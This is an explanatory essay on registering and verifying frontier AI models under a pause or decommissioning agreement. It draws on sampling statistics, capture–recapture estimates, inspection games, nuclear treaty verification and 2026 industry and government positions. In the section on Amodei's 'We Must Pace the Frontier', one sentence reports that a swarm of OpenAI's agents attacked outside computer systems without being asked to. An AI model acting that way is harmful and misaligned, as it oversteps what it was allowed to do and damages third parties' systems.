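# Registering and verifying frontier AI models under a pause or decommissioning agreement

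## What a pause or decommissioning agreement would have to count

A pause agreement commits AI developers, or the states that host them, to stop specified training, use or release of AI models for a time, while the models continue to exist. Decommissioning takes an existing model out of use permanently, either by placing it in sealed custody or by deleting every copy. Both concern frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws often define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. No agreement of either kind was in force in early December 2026. To work, an agreement of either kind would need a list of the models each party holds and a way to check whether the list is accurate and complete.

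Suppose three developers agree to stop using every model above a certain level of capability, and appoint a verifier to check whether they comply. The verifier can find the models on sale by reading the companies' websites. But one company may also have a model that finished training last month and that only its staff can use. Another may keep an older model on a research cluster for comparison, and the third may have sent a copy of a model to a contractor two years ago and forgotten about it. The agreement covers these models if they are above the agreed level, but the verifier doesn't know they exist.

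### Models, copies and lists

A developer stores a model as files of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that it doesn't lose the whole run to a hardware fault. An early checkpoint is a poor model, but one from the last days of a run may be almost as capable as the finished model. A developer that handed over the finished model and kept a late checkpoint would therefore have given up very little.

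Developers also make derivative models from existing ones. They train a finished model further for a particular job, merge two models, compress one so that it runs on fewer chips, or train a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. Compression can change nearly every number in the file and still keep most of the model's capability. Imitation is a harder case because the new model need not share any weights with the one it learned from.

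A product is the name of a service, and the company can change the model behind it overnight or run several at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the three developers sells a single product that draws on a finished model, thirty checkpoints, a compressed version that is cheaper to run and four versions with further training for large customers. The company then has 36 distinct sets of weights, and if it stores each set in three places, it has 108 copies. An agreement would have to specify whether to count the one product, the 36 sets of weights or the 108 copies. A verifier can test each set of weights once to find out which models are too capable to run, but must account for all 108 copies to confirm deletion.

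The company's inventory is everything in scope that it holds, reported or not. Its declaration is its statement of that inventory. The register is the list that the verifier builds from the declarations and corrects as checks find errors. Nobody outside the company sees the inventory directly, and in a large company perhaps nobody inside sees all of it.

### Correctness, completeness and screening

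A developer's declaration is correct if it accurately describes what it lists, and complete if it lists everything it should. For example, a developer that describes four models accurately but omits a fifth has made a correct but incomplete declaration, while listing all five but understating what the fifth can do would make it complete but incorrect. A verifier can check correctness by picking an entry and examining the model, but to check completeness it has to look for things that aren't on the list.

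Screening comes after both. The verifier tests each registered model against the agreement's criteria and decides whether it may run, must be held or must be deleted. Only registered models are screened, so even a flawless test of dangerous capability would miss a model that its owner did not register.

Nor is there a flawless test. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed that companies set capability thresholds partly by perplexity, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* describes as OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text of n pieces, then

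perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. The figure depends on the test text and on how the model splits text into pieces, and companies differ on both. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's own figures, because they come from its internal code. A verifier could solve the comparison problem by running the same test on every model itself, but it would again need to know which models exist.

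### What has to stop and what has to go

Under a pause, the verifier must establish that specified training or use has stopped, and much of the difficulty is in distinguishing it from work that is still allowed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example when it delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a mass of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that this research would recover some of the lost time. An inspector at an Anthropic data centre in December would presumably have found the chips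 busy, and would have needed to tell the permitted work from the postponed work.

That delay was one company's own decision, not a treaty requirement. OpenAI also acted on its own in September when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI later complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to comparable standards. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's essay left open who would verify the limits it proposed and what would happen to a laboratory that broke them.

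Decommissioning requires the verifier to establish that no usable copy of the model remains, or, if the parties choose custody, that none remains outside the sealed store. This is harder to show than a pause, because the verifier can inspect a paused model again later, while a deleted model leaves nothing to examine and any surviving copy could be anywhere. A forgotten backup need not break a pause if nobody runs it, but its existence alone defeats a decommissioning from the start.

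### Two terabytes and a data centre

The sizes involved explain why completeness is so hard to check. Take a model with one trillion parameters, a parameter being one of the learned numbers, and suppose that the developer stores each in two bytes, a common format:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

That fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. A network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer the file in about 27 minutes.

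Training the same model is an industrial undertaking. A standard rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. With 20 trillion tokens that comes to

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An Nvidia H100, a chip that serves as the usual unit for counting AI hardware, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ of these a second in a large training run. A hundred thousand of them would need about 35 days, and at roughly 700 watts each the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. These are round numbers for one imaginary model, and a design that uses only part of its parameters on each token would need a good deal less. The gap between a drive in a drawer and a month's output of a very large building survives any reasonable adjustment.

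Running a model falls in between. The weights have to fit in the chips' memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 2 terabytes of weights takes 25 chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, which fits on seven chips in a single server. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, but a small group with one hidden copy wouldn't need to do that.

A new training run leaves large traces in chip purchases, power bills, cooling equipment and the memories of the staff who worked on it, while a stored copy of a model leaves hardly any. A verifier can reasonably hope to notice the next frontier model while it is being trained. For models that already exist, it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as records of past runs that must have produced something. This is also a reason to start counting early, because each model a company finishes before an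 agreement begins becomes harder to detect.

Theft makes the count harder because a developer could honestly declare every copy it knew about while a stolen, working copy remained missing from the register. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining the delay at Anthropic partly by the need to improve "the security guarding its model weights". UA.News adds that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

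### Who wanted what, July to December 2026

People in the industry have mostly asked for the means to slow down rather than for a stop. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The count on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later reached 1,386, including Amodei and Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observes, so the signatures can't be counted as votes for a pause. The signatories also disagree among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate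 pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He stated that pacing did not mean halting training. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

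Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine lists its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. On 3 December officials and companies set dates for some of these measures. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. None of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to declare which models it holds.

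On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits on using AI to improve AI. Its best-known provision is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei also wants the government to have the authority to halt a particular model that has become too powerful to contain easily. Even this milder plan needs some kind of register, because an inspector enforcing the waiting period has to know that a new model exists, when it became usable and what the company is doing with it.

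Amodei, though, called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar disagree, and in September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Sanders argues that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model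 will pose, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerous development with official permission. Supporters of an international halt concede that it would be costly for industry and financial markets, but they think the risks of a race to superintelligence are greater.

Westover and Sheffield's point seems to me the strongest of these, and it reaches beyond Amodei's plan.

If no test can sort safe models from dangerous ones, then screening under any agreement is unreliable, and the cautious course is to hold every registered model above a crude threshold, such as an amount of training computation. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has not called for a halt, lends the premise some support. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its finding of "no reliable evidence" that current safety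 techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. None of this shows that a halt could be enforced. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is fundamentally about enforcement, and it would weaken if a verifier could show that a rival had stopped, though his other two reasons would stand.

Some people want neither a pause nor a mandatory slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in remarks that Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reprints from an Axios column. He argued that large laboratories with a single model family can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models inside ordinary businesses. His objection is partly about which models to count. A high threshold would exempt most of these small models, but some derivatives of frontier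 models would still exceed it. According to the column, safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and alter.

No pause or decommissioning agreement had emerged by early December. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control, transparency, independent assessment and public benefit, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to 27–28 November 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) cautions that Britain will need the support of the United States and China.

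## The mathematics of an incomplete register

A verifier with a register of 300 models will rarely have time to examine every one thoroughly, so it has to check a sample and judge the rest by it. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades, and the formulas they use to calculate how many entries to check apply when some entries may be false, but don't help with models missing from the register.

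### How many entries to check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to confirm that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Its manual of statistics for inspectors, IAEA (1982), gives a formula for the number of items to check. Applied to a register, it is

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

N is the number of entries in the register, and d is the number of false entries the verifier wants to be able to catch. β is the risk it accepts of picking none of them. n is the number of entries it must pick at random and check. A single false entry in the sample counts as detection.

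To see where this comes from, take one false entry. If the verifier picks n of the N entries at random, that entry escapes with probability 1 − n/N. Given that it has escaped, a second one escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), a third with probability 1 − n/(N − 2), and so on. Multiplying all d factors gives the chance of missing every false entry. The factors are nearly equal, so replacing each with the middle one changes little:

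β ≈ (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d

Solving for n gives the formula. Krieger and Burr tested the IAEA's approximation against an exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample size was the same or at most three lower.

Suppose 10 of the 300 entries are false and the verifier accepts a 5% risk of missing them all. Then

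n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) × (300 − 4.5) ≈ 0.259 × 295.5 ≈ 76.5

so it needs 77 checks, about a quarter of the register. With five false entries it needs 135, and with three it needs 189. With only one, the formula gives 0.95 × 300 = 285, which is nearly the whole register.

Nuclear inspectors rarely face that last case, because a state that wants a useful amount of material usually has to take it from many containers. In one of the manual's examples, a store has 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium in each. Anyone who wants 1,500 kilograms must falsify the records of 75 containers, and an inspector who checks 470 containers has a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified record. A developer that wants to understate what its best model can do needs to falsify only one entry. Sampling therefore saves the verifier very little work in the case it should worry about most, so the verifier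 would do better to examine every entry above a rough size threshold.

The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false entry it checks. The manual describes inspectors tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right, which exposes an empty container but not a slightly underweight one. If a test of a model exposes a false description only half the time, the verifier needs about 153 checks to catch at least one of ten false entries, and a single false entry has an even chance of going undetected even if the verifier checks all 300.

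Spreading the false entries among several companies doesn't help the cheating companies as a group. If three companies have 100 entries each, checking 26 at each company still gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false entries, however the companies divide them. But a company with three of the ten has only about a 60% chance of being caught.

### What a sample can't reach

Under the IAEA manual, inspectors draw their sample from the facility's own list. An item missing from that list has no chance of being selected, even if the sample grows from 77 to all 300 entries. A verifier that finds all 300 entries accurate has learned nothing about whether a 301st model exists.

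Nuclear inspectors can also count the containers in a store and check the total against the records. They then draw up a material balance, which compares the amount of material on record with the amount measured. Inspectors cannot count model files by physically searching a building. Chips are easier to count, but even *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes random inspections of AI chips, relies on the verifier knowing which chips each developer owns.

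### The models most likely to be missing

A register that lists nearly every model can still miss a large share of the prohibited ones. Suppose developers hold 40 models, four of which are prohibited by an agreement. The register lists 38 models and omits two, both prohibited. It is 95% complete by count, but a perfect screening test applied to every entry would find only two of the four prohibited models.

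If a developer omitted two models at random, the chance that both would be prohibited would be (4/40) × (3/39), or about 0.8%. But a developer gains nothing by hiding a model it is allowed to keep, and it has most reason to hide the models it would lose. *Statistical Concepts of Deceit and Detection* similarly assumes that an inspected party reports truthfully while it complies and falsifies its reports to cover a violation. Unless the falsification is perfect, the inspector may be able to use the declared data against the violator. For example, a developer that omits a model but truthfully declares its chips has to explain what those chips were doing for a month.

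Honest omissions may also skew toward more capable models, because a late checkpoint or a model that only staff use probably has less paperwork than a product on sale and may be more capable.

The share of prohibited models that the verifier finds is the share on the register multiplied by the share of those that the test detects. In the example, a test that detects 90% of the prohibited models it is applied to would find 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of all prohibited models on average. A perfect test would raise this to 50%, while registering one of the two missing models would raise it to 67.5% with the test unchanged.

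### Estimating what two lists both miss

With a second, separately compiled list, the verifier can estimate how many models are missing from both. The method is called capture–recapture because ecologists developed it to count animals. They mark and release a first catch, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that statisticians also use it to count people, including casualties of armed conflict and victims of modern slavery.

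Suppose that developers declare 120 models. The verifier then finds evidence of 90 models in computing logs and storage invoices, and 80 of those were declared. The two lists together cover 120 + 90 − 80 = 130 models. The records contain evidence of 80 of the 120 declared models, or two-thirds. If they also contain evidence of two-thirds of the undeclared models, then the 10 that the verifier found imply a total of 15, so five are on neither list.

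The Chapman estimator makes a small correction to this reasoning, because the simple ratio tends to run high when the lists are short. With n₁ models on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is

T = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (121 × 91)/81 − 1 ≈ 135

The usual standard error for this estimate is about 2.9. Even if every assumption holds, the true total could plausibly be anything from the 130 already seen to about 141.

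The verifier also has to recognise the same model on both lists. If it misses five of the 80 matches because a log uses code names, the overlap falls to 75 and the estimate rises to 144, which adds nine models that don't exist.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that an undeclared model is as likely to appear in the records as a declared one. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives a medical example in which this assumption fails. Researchers checking a cancer registry often compare death certificates with hospital discharge records, but both are more likely to include severe cases. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance and look more complete than they are. According to *On the estimation of population size* (2017), this kind of dependence is common in public health and makes the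 standard two-list estimate too low.

Deliberate concealment creates the same dependence. A developer that leaves a model out of its declaration will also try to remove it from the logs. Suppose developers erase eight of the 10 undeclared models from the logs before the verifier arrives. The second list shrinks to 82 models, the overlap stays at 80, and the estimate falls from 135 to 123, even though at least 130 models exist. Better concealment brings the estimate closer to the declared number, so a close match may be the result of thorough cheating.

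The estimate can also be too high if declarations mainly cover products and the records mainly cover research models, because few models then appear on both lists. More lists would help, particularly from cloud companies and chip suppliers that have no reason to protect the developer, but *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* warns that even elaborate statistical models of many lists rest on assumptions that researchers can't verify. A verifier that suspects concealment should treat the estimate as closer to a minimum than a best guess. The 10 undeclared models in the records are more useful to it than the estimate of five others, because it can ask the developers about each of the 10.

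### What a search that finds nothing proves

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is concealing a model, and carries out a search that would find a concealed model 60% of the time. The search finds nothing. Out of 100 developers in this position, 20 would be concealing something, and the search would catch 12 of them and miss eight. The 80 honest ones would also pass. Of the 88 that passed, eight would be hiding a model:

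(0.2 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.08/0.88 ≈ 9%

So the search has roughly halved the suspicion. A second search of the same quality would bring it down to about 4%, but only if its chance of success didn't depend on what the first had missed. If the first team failed because the model was on a drive in somebody's house, a second team that searches the same data centres will miss it too.

The main worry is that the 60% chance of a search finding a hidden model is too high. If the true chance is 30%, a search that finds nothing leaves the probability of concealment at 15%. A verifier could measure the chance by having a separate team hide test models and counting how many the verifier's searchers find.

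If the search also wrongly flags 5% of the 80 honest developers, it will add four false accusations to the 12 correct ones, and a quarter of all accusations will be wrong. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no part of verification will work perfectly, and verdicts are likely to be probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a party is complying. Governments would have to decide in advance how to respond to such a probability.

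### One surviving copy

Deletion is less forgiving than inspection, because a single surviving copy defeats it. If a developer has 100 copies of a model, destroys each with probability 0.99, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To reduce the chance of any copy surviving to 1%, the developer would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each copy, or one failure in 10,000.

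Deletion failures are unlikely to be independent. If a deletion command misses one backup system, it may miss every copy there. This makes total success more likely than the formula implies, because the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer places, but when deletion does fail, many copies may survive together. The calculation also covers only copies that the developer knows about. A copy missing from the developer's records survives unless someone happens to destroy it.

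Sampling doesn't help the verifier much here either. If one of 100 supposedly erased copies survives, the verifier would have to check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### When imperfect detection still deters

A register can be useful without being perfect, because a party planning to exploit a gap has to consider what happens if the gap is smaller than it thought. Inspection games model this choice mathematically, with an inspector who has limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces the inspected party to comply.

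Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the simplest version for a treaty. Complying is worth zero to the inspected party, a violation that escapes detection brings a gain G, and a detected one brings a penalty S. If β is again the chance of escaping detection, cheating is worth on average

β × G − (1 − β) × S

The party is better off complying when this is below zero, which happens when the chance of detection, 1 − β, is greater than G/(G + S). The table applies this break-even point to the register of 300 entries.

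| Gain compared with penalty | Break-even chance of detection | Checks if 10 entries are false | Checks if 1 entry is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10% | 4 | 30 |
| Equal | 50% | 20 | 150 |
| 9 times | 90% | 61 | 270 |
| 19 times | 95% | 77 | 285 |

If the penalty equals the gain, 20 checks are enough to deter a developer from falsifying ten entries, compared with the 77 required under the 95% standard. If the penalty is nine times the gain, four checks are enough.

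Sampling the register cannot find a model that was left off it, so no penalty can make sampling a deterrent to omission. Deterrence has to come from searches outside the register. A search with a 60% chance of finding a hidden model deters any party whose gain from hiding it is less than one and a half times the penalty, although it would miss four hidden models in ten.

Timing also affects the incentive to cheat. In *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the violator's gain grows for as long as the violation goes unnoticed. One of the games can be pictured as a year that ends with an inspection certain to find any violation. Without an earlier visit, a party that starts cheating on the first day gains for four quarters, so the penalty must exceed four quarters' gain to deter it. The inspector can add one surprise visit, after the first, second or third quarter, which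 catches any violation then under way. The best plan is to choose those dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which doesn't require knowing the gain or the penalty. The violator can then expect at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, before detection, so the penalty needed falls by more than half. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because no verifier could guarantee that a year-end inspection would find a hidden model.

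These results depend on inspections coming as a surprise. Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where dodging the fare stops paying once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. The city's figures roughly fitted this rule, but in 1997 its treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them. Developers could also learn to spot inspections coming. In an early arms control model by Melvin Dresher, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits and cheat without fear of inspection after the last permitted one.

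If everyone complies, inspections produce nothing but occasional false alarms, which harm both sides, so the inspector is tempted to stop. Once it stops, the inspected party has a reason to cheat again. Avenhaus shows that full compliance is unstable for this reason when the two sides choose independently, but that it can hold if the inspector credibly commits in advance to keep inspecting at a suitable false-alarm rate. A verifier for AI models would therefore need a budget that doesn't shrink after several years without a violation.

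The weakest part of the theory is its inputs. Nobody knows what a hidden frontier model would be worth to a company or a state, and the value surely differs between them. IAEA administrators once tried to avoid this problem by applying a single technical standard to states with different incentives. Avenhaus and Krieger recall the statistician Carl Bennett's comment that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". If a state believed that one hidden model would give it a lasting military advantage, its gain might be a hundred times any penalty others could impose, and deterring it would take a detection rate above 99%. Even a moderate chance of detection might be enough to deter a company that mainly wants to keep selling to the public, if it would face a fine and lose its licence.

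Penalties can't deter forgetfulness, and they can make its effects worse. Suppose a company discovers an old copy that it failed to declare. If the penalty for a hidden model is 100, the chance of detection is 60%, and the company gains 20 if the copy goes undetected, its expected loss from staying silent is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52. The company will declare the copy if the penalty for a late correction is less than 52. If the verifier imposed the full penalty of 100 for a late correction, the company would have a reason to keep the copy off the register.

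## Nuclear weapons and materials: checking a state's declaration

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, exchanged lists of nuclear missiles for more than three decades and sent inspectors to check the lists. Meanwhile, the IAEA had to judge whether states had declared all their uranium and plutonium. Its task was harder because enough plutonium for a bomb is about the size of a grapefruit, which is easier to hide than a missile.

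### Lists of missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side handed over an updated list on 1 June 1988, the day the treaty entered into force. According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites, including 846 missiles, and the Soviet Union declared 5,439 items at 130 sites, including 1,846 missiles. The lists gave each site's coordinates to the second of latitude and longitude, along with photographs, site plans, and the length, diameter and weight of each missile stage.

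Both sides had to list missiles in storage as well as those ready to fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, which reproduces the treaty's data, lists 689 American intermediate-range missiles, of which 260 were not deployed, and 826 Soviet ones, of which 356 were not deployed. A list of deployed missiles alone would have missed about two-fifths of the total. Similarly, a list of AI products misses models that only staff use.

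Baseline inspections, which establish a starting count, covered every declared site between 1 July and 29 August 1988. Inspectors had to confirm or correct the data. They could look inside any building, container or vehicle at least as large as the items on the list, which made the search manageable because a missile several metres long fits in few places. Inspections continued after the baseline, and by June 1994 American teams had carried out 749 and Soviet or Russian teams 554, according to Federation of American Scientists figures. By then the two sides had eliminated every missile on the lists.

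In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria held SS-23 missiles, a banned type, which the Soviet Union had transferred to them before the treaty and left off its lists. Inspectors could not have found these missiles by visiting declared Soviet sites. The treaty also did not cover nuclear warheads, which the parties could reuse on other weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

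The list outlasted the Soviet Union, which had helped draw it up. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), six of the twelve successor states had INF sites that the United States could inspect, and four of them continued to exchange notifications with Washington. AI companies merge and split more often than states do, so a register would need rules about who inherits an entry.

START I, in force from December 1994 to December 2009, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads. The parties attributed an agreed number of warheads to each missile or bomber instead of counting them directly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* explains, and relied partly on data from test flights to check how many a missile could carry. They also put permanent serial numbers on mobile missiles, which are easy to hide, so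 an inspector who found an unlisted number would have found a violation.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) reports that START I named three suspect sites for each party that the other party could inspect. New START, its successor, dropped that list. It also needed no new baseline inspections, because the United States already had data from 15 years of START I inspections.

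New START, which took effect in February 2011, capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The parties had 45 days to make their first declarations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and updated them every six months. Between updates, they notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. There were 43 types of notification, according to a State Department presentation. Every long-range missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory, so that American satellites could watch for it.

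Inspectors could now check actual warheads. At the start of a visit to a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The visitors picked one missile and looked. They could do this ten times a year. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have had a 65% chance of catching at least one:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

By 1 February 2023 the parties had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). But much of both arsenals was outside the treaty's limits. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Warheads in storage didn't count, and neither did shorter-range tactical weapons, of which Russia has more. The treaty didn't limit missiles in storage either, although the Arms Control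 Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the parties tracked them to reduce fears of hidden stocks.

### When the declarations stopped

Both governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to resume them in August 2022, but Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February. The United States stopped sending its data in March and its notifications in June.

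Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so a few more would have broken the treaty. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia did not greatly exceed the limits in 2024, but judged that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites could rule out a large build-up but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. The department added that inspections and data would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it.

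New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026), but neither country has to send the other the data needed to check compliance. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

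### Iraq: an accurate account of the wrong buildings

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and confirmed that the enriched uranium fuel Iraq had declared for its reactors was there. But they could visit only agreed points in declared facilities, and some of Iraq's secret work went on elsewhere on the same site.

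After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its material usable in nuclear weapons. Iraq first denied having any, then listed the reactor fuel that the IAEA already knew about. In June 1991, inspectors acting on intelligence went to a military site near Fallujah and photographed trucks leaving with calutrons, machines that use large magnets to enrich uranium. Iraq admitted to several enrichment programmes in July. In September, another team found documents in Baghdad that described work on a bomb, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days to get the papers back.

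A senior official's defection in 1995 led to the release of many more documents. They showed that, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to extract the uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could stop it. Even material that Iraq had declared accurately was therefore at risk of being used in a weapon.

By 1997 the IAEA had compared documents, equipment, interviews and samples, and believed it had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme. It cautioned that any attempt to prove the absence of easily concealed things would leave some uncertainty. This uncertainty had political consequences. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme, but the United States and its allies invaded that month, partly on the claim that Iraq had done so. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

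### North Korea: the age of the plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, where it extracted plutonium from spent fuel, and took samples of the waste.

The samples revealed when the plutonium had been separated. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time in years since separation is roughly

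t = (14.3/ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

An americium-241 to plutonium-241 ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated about one year earlier, 0.10 about two years and 0.15 nearly three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, the samples should all have given the same age. Their ages instead indicated at least three operations between 1989 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium, although both should have come from the same fuel.

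The IAEA could tell that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. In February 1993 it demanded access to two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste, based partly on American satellite pictures. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. Inspectors might still have learned from the reactor's fuel how long it had been in use, and so whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load. But in 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel without letting them set aside the rods they needed. American intelligence agencies thought that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but inspectors never established whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

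### South Africa: rebuilding the account from production records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before any inspector arrived. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and soon declared its stock of nuclear material to the IAEA, but did not say how it had used the highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons in March 1993. By then the government had destroyed much of the weapons documentation, but it had kept the operating records of its enrichment plant. It also let inspectors visit sites and interview staff well beyond its formal obligations.

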